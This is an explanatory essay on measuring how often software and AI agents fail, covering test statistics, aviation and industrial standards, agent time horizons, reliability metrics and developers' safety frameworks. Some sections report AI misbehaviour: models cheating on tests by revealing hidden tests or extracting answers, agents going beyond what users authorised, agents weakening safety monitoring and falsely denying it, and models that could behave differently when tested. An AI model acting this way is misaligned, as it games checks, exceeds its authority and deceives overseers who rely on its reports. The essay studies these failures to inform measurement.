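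Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. One solution is to rely less on software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate backup systems. By the rule of three, a tester could support that figure by running 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

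Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software judging the results could recognise a failure. Some readers had credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They replied that they had never set one, because how low a failure rate testing can show depends on the system and the money available.

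### Why aviation software has no failure rate

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit does not cover software errors. The committee that wrote DO-178, the aviation software standard, considered setting a separate maximum probability for them. Littlewood and Strigini report that it decided no method then available could estimate such a probability reliably enough.

The standard requires developers to work more carefully when a software failure could do more harm. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. At levels closer to A, developers have to do more reviews and tests, and people other than the programmers have to check more of the work.

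Careful work probably makes software safer, but nobody can convert the level of care a standard requires into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that the standard requires a very low failure probability but allows evidence that can't demonstrate it. They see the same problem in IEC 61508, the industrial standard with four safety integrity levels. In 2011, its users still disagreed about what following the recommended practices for a given level showed about the finished system.

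Others have used the same argument to defend DO-178, since a number nobody can check adds nothing. The argument is a good reason to leave a failure rate out of level A, but a weaker one for less critical software, where a test may be able to verify the target. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk in such cases.

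### Miles without a death

The RAND Corporation applied this kind of calculation to automated cars in 2016. American drivers have roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance.

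That distance is now achievable. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the distance is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to 570 million. Showing that cars meet the indicative European limit of one death per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours of driving, or 900 million miles at 30 miles an hour.

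Milder crashes provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers on Waymo's roads have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that injuries and deaths fall together, which seems likely for most crashes but could be wrong for a rare fault at high speed.

### Where the formula fails for AI

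The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose an AI agent passes 3,000 tests, of which 30 involve an unusual kind of request. The rule gives a maximum failure rate of 0.1%. But passing those 30 tests doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% on the unusual requests. If such requests make up a tenth of real use, the agent could fail almost 1% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another.

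Related tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the 3,000 tests are 100 situations, each worded in 30 ways, and an agent that mishandles a situation does so whatever the wording, the tester has in effect run only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3% instead of 0.1%. Having a second agent check the first also provides less assurance than an independent check if both use the same model, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together.

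Undetected failures also weaken the result. If the person or program marking the tests catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Subtle mistakes in long pieces of work are easy to miss and may be among the most harmful.

Developers replace AI models every few months, and the count of test hours should arguably start again each time. Even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time. One copy of a model running for four months accumulates about 2,900 hours, enough to show a failure rate of about one in 1,000 per hour. Running 10,000 copies for the same period could show a rate of about one in ten million, but the next model may be ready by then.

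A system that behaves differently during tests is a worse problem, because running more tests doesn't help. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted, so any number of such tests would have given the same misleading result. An AI model that can distinguish a test from real work could do something similar, even if nobody designed it to. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't use the rule of three to check whether the tests are realistic enough.

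### Learning after release

Since tests before release can demonstrate only limited reliability, a developer can release a system gradually. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less strict target early in a system's life, as long as everyone treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Under their formula for estimating that risk, an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure has a 50% chance of completing another 10,000 without one, but a 91% chance of completing another 1,000.

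Ten steps of 1,000 tasks together carry the same 50-50 risk as one step of 10,000. Going slowly helps only if the developer uses the pauses to investigate near misses or limits the early steps to tasks in which people can undo the damage.

Monitoring a deployed system can find failures that are too rare for any test to find. If an agent fails once in a million tasks and customers give it ten million tasks a month, it will fail about ten times in the first month. The developer can then correct the fault, but only after customers have suffered the failures. That may be acceptable when the failures are misdirected messages, but not when they cost lives.

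Bayesian methods let a developer count evidence from earlier models. Suppose a predecessor completed 100,000 tasks without a failure, and an analyst counts each as a tenth of a test on the new model. That adds 10,000 trials to the 3,000 new ones and lowers the upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.02%. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of one-tenth as the weight, and nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two models are.

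A strong prior belief can leave testing with almost no effect on the result. If the analyst starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in a million tasks, another 1,000 tests without a failure lower the expected failure rate by only 0.1%. The Bayesian calculation is still useful because it lets critics see how much of the result comes from the prior.

### Machine learning in European aviation

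The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for aviation systems that learn from data. It published detailed guidance in March 2024 and proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Halldale's trade press article *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will connect these requirements to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

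EASA has not set a general error rate for machine learning. Under the 2024 guidance, it expects the company seeking approval to choose its own performance measures and to set thresholds strict enough to meet the whole system's safety objectives. The company therefore has to work out what the limits on aircraft failures imply for the AI. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk, but it gave no numerical target.

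The guidance describes how a company might estimate a failure probability from test results. The company lists the ways the AI could fail and measures how often the AI makes the relevant errors. It then adds a margin for the difference between performance on the development data and on new cases. If the error rate is 1% on the development data and could be half a percentage point higher on new cases, the company should assume 1.5%. If that is too high, the company can change how the model learns, find a tighter estimate of the difference, or redesign the system around the AI so that fewer errors cause harm.

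An average can hide high error rates in particular conditions, so EASA also wants the company to find where errors cluster. EASA acknowledges that it is still difficult to connect probabilities in machine learning with aviation's safety analysis. A company that relies on duplicate systems should check that their errors are uncorrelated, the assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

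The AI also needs a way to detect situations it wasn't designed for, and the wider system needs a safe response to them. After approval, the company has to record data in service and watch for signs that the safety margin is shrinking. Certified systems are not allowed to learn while in operation. The company has to train each new version separately and introduce it through a controlled process, so it knows which version its evidence describes.

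For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in the parts of a system that need the two highest levels of software assurance, A and B. It cites limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the requirements at those levels. The restriction also keeps machine learning out of the parts whose failure limits are hardest to test. Level C corresponds to major failures, which aviation rules allow about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with 100 copies running continuously.

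## Measuring how often AI agents fail

Today's AI agents fail often enough that testers can usually measure their error rates in days or weeks, whereas measuring very rare failures takes years. It is harder to tell what a measured rate means for tasks that are longer, messier or more important than those tested.

### From steps to tasks

An agent that edits a program or books a trip may take hundreds of steps. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, any mistake spoils the task, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

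| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To complete 100-step tasks with three nines, the agent therefore needs five nines on every step.

Mistakes in real tasks are often not independent. Suppose an agent doing 100-step tasks misreads its instructions in 1% of them and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It gets 99% of its steps right and completes 99% of its tasks. If its mistakes were independent, the same rate per step would mean completing only 37% of tasks. Calculating the success rate per task from the rate per step therefore requires knowing how the mistakes cluster.

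The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because an agent may get worse as a task goes on. Rabanser and colleagues cite an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which invented facts and became hostile in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. An agent with a 99% success rate on each step has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake. If its success rate drops to 98% for the last 50 steps, that chance falls to 22%.

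Agents can also correct themselves. A coding agent that tests its own program may find and fix a mistake before handing over the work. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes only half, the chance is 61%. But the agent has to notice the mistake while it can still undo it, and some actions, such as sending a payment to the wrong person, usually can't be undone.

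### Succeeding every time

The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. If it succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and for the same agent pass@5 is 99.97%. Pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick out the attempt that worked, as when tests show whether a program is correct. An agent that answers customers gets one attempt at each request, so pass^k is the better guide to how reliably it will handle their requests.

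Testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, so the score depends on how evenly failures are spread across tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of only 3%.

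GPT-5's pattern is more useful to a company, because the company can find out which tasks the agent handles and give it only those. The company would need many runs to be sure, though, because an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row.

### The length of task an agent can complete

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), a team at METR, proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. This horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster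 than people on the tasks they complete.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's results, lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as two hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes.

The 50% level is convenient to measure because an agent near it succeeds and fails often, which lets testers locate the point with relatively few tasks. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99%, but the 50% horizon would hardly change.

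METR published the latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at the usual 50% success rate), and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

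Estimates of individual time horizons are uncertain, especially for long horizons. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that people had often guessed how long those would take. METR has since added longer tasks.

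The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that if these times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A company that gave an agent tasks at its 50% horizon would have to redo half of them. That might be worthwhile if checking is quick and failures do no harm, but METR did not choose 50% as a standard for acceptable performance. METR's test tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

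The difference could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates for tasks like METR's. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the estimates are extrapolated from the models' scores on other tests, not measured by METR. But OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

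### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task involves. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% horizon of H would complete a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/H)

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The model can also be used to estimate horizons that nobody has measured. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

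Later results fit this model only loosely. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25. The reason may be that some tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, so it fails them even when they are short, though it may complete much longer tasks without such an obstacle. This would explain why GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length.

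*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. If GPT-5's failure rate were constant per minute of human time, it would fail nearly ten times as often on 30-minute tasks as on three-minute ones. The finding also means that raising AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

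The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates a company would want. This table extends GPT-5's results once with Ord's constant rate and once with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both of METR's figures.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with a METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
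| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

GPT-5 is an old model, and the bottom rows are far outside the range METR tested. The two curves differ by a factor of about seven at 99.9% reliability, so a company that needs that level has to measure how often agents fail on its own tasks.

### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that a success rate leaves out much of what people mean by a reliable worker. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

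Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

| Dimension | What its metrics cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Agents often fail at tasks they can do, and larger models are often no more consistent |
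| Robustness (3) | The effect of faulty tools, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes many to fail |
| Predictability (3) | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds | Confidence is closer to the true success rate, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
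| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks rules, and how severely | The newest models break fewer rules, and the commonest violation is a wrong charge or refund |

Consistency matters for fairness as well as convenience. An airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases treats customers differently for no reason. Human review is less useful when an agent's failures are hard to predict, because the agent can't flag which cases to check.

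Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The small gains are partly due to how they define reliability. They score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, but four successes and one failure score 0.36. An early agent that consistently failed could therefore start with a high score and have little room to improve.

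On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, two agents have the same overall reliability score of 0.76, but one completes 28% of tasks and the other 47%. Across all 15 agents, reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. A company could use the reliability metrics to choose between two agents of similar accuracy, but a minimum reliability score would not by itself rule out an agent that fails most of the time.

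Measuring agents was also error-prone. In the first version of the study, a mistake in the consistency formula scored every task on which the five runs disagreed as zero. The researchers found that agents could get the answers to GAIA from a file in the test environment or from copies online. They fixed both problems before the final version.

### Three to five nines

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% "in order for reliability to become a non-issue". They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

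They give the 99.9% figure in response to the objection that if an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps people can tolerate the other 1%, even if nobody can predict which cases will go wrong. They disagree when the stakes are high, and think an agent must be right 99.9% of the time before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. That position is reasonable, but they offer no calculation that leads to 99.9% rather than 99% or 99.99%.

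The figure also doesn't specify whether it applies to tasks, decisions or steps. As the compounding table shows, 99.9% accuracy per step leaves a 10% failure rate on tasks of 100 steps. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers can't yet give agents an ordinary failure probability because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face, or under what conditions it will work. A requirement of 99.9% accuracy also depends on agreement about these three things.

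Existing thresholds for high-stakes systems don't all fall within the range either. The FDA accepted a sensitivity of 87% for IDx-DR, the eye-screening software. In aviation, five nines (99.999%) per flight hour would allow one of the most serious failures every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate the FAA allows. Both uses are high-stakes, but their errors have very different consequences.

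According to the blog post, each additional nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, will probably be about as hard to reach as the last. The post therefore rejects a straight-line projection of agents' past reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years.

But equally hard steps could still come quickly. In Ord's model, making an agent's horizon ten times as long cuts its failure rate on short tasks about tenfold, which adds a nine to its reliability. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, each added nine takes a year. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete about 98.3% of one-hour tasks today, reach 99.9% in about 15 months, and reach 99.999% two years after that. Under the less favourable METR-type curve with GPT-5's slope, reaching 99.9% would take about two years and 99.999% about four and a half.

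These projections assume that the trend continues and that real work resembles METR's tasks. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter, as Naam's comparison suggests for OpenAI, each date is about a year and a half later. METR's trend gives little support for doubting that agents will reach three nines, though that doubt may turn out to be right.

The Princeton tests were too small to show that an agent had reached the target. They ran each task five times, for a total of 955 runs. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would show only that the error rate was below about 0.3%. The evidence would be weaker than that because runs of the same task are not independent.

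### A number without its denominator

Rabanser and colleagues support their view that safety depends on severity by citing SIL 4, the highest industrial safety integrity level. They write that it requires a dangerous failure probability of "less than 10⁻⁵", or one in 100,000, but don't say whether this is per use, per hour or per year.

The standard sets one limit per use and another per hour. A table from PR electronics, a maker of industrial equipment, shows that neither limit for SIL 4 is one in 100,000.

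| How a reader takes "less than one in 100,000" | SIL 4's actual limit | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Each time the system has to act | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too strict |
| Per hour of operation | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 times too loose |

One in 100,000 is the lowest failure probability in the SIL 4 range for systems that rarely act, and the quotation gives it as the highest. As an hourly failure rate, it is the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety level. The mistake doesn't affect the study's results, because none of its metrics use the figure. But a company that copied the figure into a contract for an agent that runs all day could ask for SIL 1 protection while believing it had asked for SIL 4.

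### Would an employer accept the work?

Some newer tests measure whether an agent's work is good enough for the people who would use it. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results for six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

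These averages don't measure how often the models succeed, because a model could earn 82% on every task and still fail them all if the missing 18% is what makes a report usable. By the employee standard, all six models failed every time. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. The same work can therefore pass or fail depending on whom the employer would otherwise have hired, much as IBM's speech system beat one transcriber but lost to two.

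Hong also found that the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This limits how much they can gain from self-correction, since an agent that prefers its own draft has no reason to change it.

METR included similar tasks in its November update. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. METR still rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

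FrontierCode 2.0, a test launched by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, borrows a standard from open-source projects. It grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. A maintainer may reject working code if it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project, so the test covers faults that automatic checks miss. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison Anthropic published in November.

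A rejected change takes some of the maintainer's time, while a bad change that the maintainer accepts can harm everyone who uses the program. A score of 49.1% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's changes would do damage. A project deciding whether to accept AI contributions would need to know how often maintainers accept bad changes from the model, and how often they reject changes by human programmers.

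### When agents cheat

Cheating can inflate an agent's success rate. METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating. On METR's standard setup, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one case it hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes overstates what the model can do, but counting them as failures can understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

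The security company Gray Swan measures cheating directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a company's choice of model makes a large difference. The figures are less useful for predicting how often an agent will cheat in ordinary work, where the opportunities and incentives to cheat may be different. An average can also hide a high rate in one scenario. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average rate of 0.8%, but a company whose work resembles that one scenario should expect a rate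 of 20%.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but by the rule of three, 0% over 100 trials would still allow a true rate of almost 3%.

### Nineteen incidents out of how many?

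By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many times the agents ran. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, or about one in 53 million if there were a billion.

The 19 cases are also only those that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it, and may seem more dangerous than a competitor that hardly looks. The concentration in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse in those months, that people used them more, or that OpenAI looked more closely.

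Misbehaviour that weakens monitoring makes other misbehaviour harder to count. On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases, reported by ABC News, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Any failures that the weakened monitoring missed would be absent from the published list and from a rate calculated from it.

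The published cases are still useful because a single one can prove that a failure is possible. A developer can turn it into a test and run that test thousands of times, which gives a failure rate over a known number of runs. To estimate the rate in real use, OpenAI could have people examine a random sample of its agents' runs. If they found two serious violations in 10,000 runs, the estimate would be one in 5,000, whether or not any customer had complained.

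## What developers and regulators require before release

OpenAI's list of incidents comes from agents already in use. Before release, a developer has no such record and must decide from tests whether a model is safe enough. The largest AI developers have published frameworks for this decision. Most of the thresholds in these frameworks are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.

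A capability threshold doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. Suppose a developer finds that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds a filter to block dangerous requests. If the filter misses half of them, the developer has responded to the capability threshold, but few people would call the model safe. The filter needs its own acceptance threshold, with one limit on the dangerous requests it misses and another on the harmless ones it blocks.

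### Three frameworks

The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards if it | could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts who could develop new ones, sabotage important work, or automate research | could amplify existing routes to severe harm ("High") or open up new ones ("Critical") | reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could do severe harm without them |
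| The safeguards must | support a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | form part of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

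None of the standards in the middle row is numerical. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests or safeguards a future model will need. It used to list the required controls for each capability level but found such lists "overly rigid".

Anthropic uses numbers in its capability threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic intends the doubling to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, but doesn't explain why it chose a factor of two rather than 1.5 or three.

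Anthropic recommends the standard in the table for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it regardless of what competitors do. Its 2025 policy, by contrast, promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

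Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%, and it falls only to 3.9% if one company holds back. Each company can therefore argue that holding back would barely reduce the risk, but if all five act on that argument, the risk stays at 4.9%. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

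OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of this clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level and during development for those at the Critical level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and that the framework doesn't detail the tests for either level.

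Google DeepMind (2025) describes risk assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but gives no figure for acceptable risk. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises the final step as an internal body approving the safety case. A review of the April 2026 update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall, but criticises its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement.

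### A cut-off set in advance

Anthropic has sometimes published a numerical capability threshold along with the test result. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial of whether AI helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group could use only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

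| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's cut-offs were multiples of the internet-only score, a measure it calls uplift. An uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, and one of five or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 scored below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic judged the result too close to it to rule out danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

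Anthropic in effect compared the cut-off with the highest uplift consistent with the results. This caution was sensible because the groups were small and each average was uncertain by more than ten percentage points. If the internet-only group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 would have been 2.9.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of a fivefold uplift, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even a perfect score would be only four times that. A cut-off expressed as a multiple depends heavily on how well the comparison group does, and a model could have reached this one only if that group had scored 20% or less.

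Anthropic attributes both cut-offs to a "threat analysis", but the system card doesn't include the calculation. Every participant in the trial made critical mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out. It also says it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into the real world. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raises the same question about such tests in general.

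Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative, and measures success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the standard from drifting, as it can when each new version of a medical device is compared only with the previous one.

Claude Opus 4 also attempted two long virology tasks. Anthropic would treat a score below 50% as evidence that the model was not dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was. A score in between would call for more tests. The model scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic does not explain in the card why it chose 50% and 80%. For another test, in which biosecurity experts questioned the model, Anthropic set no numerical threshold and asked the experts for a written judgement.

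Even this much detail was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, but shares them with the outside organisations that test its models.

### From numbers to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained more numbers than the current one. It required a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model would need to be at least six times the scale of the one Anthropic had tested before it had dangerous abilities. Anthropic dropped this requirement 13 months later. Anthropic (2026) says that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it.

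Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such decisions ultimately depend on "vibes". In one test of the newest model, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but asks what number would have shown that it had. Without such a number, a series of modest increases could pass the danger point unnoticed.

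People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold if the baseline is unclear. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the same model as having crossed the threshold for automated research, and cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. That looks close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it expected and with the fastest it saw before AI contributed much. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a decline in other sources of progress halved it, the overall pace would stay the same, and the model would not have crossed the threshold under the definition Anthropic clarified in July.

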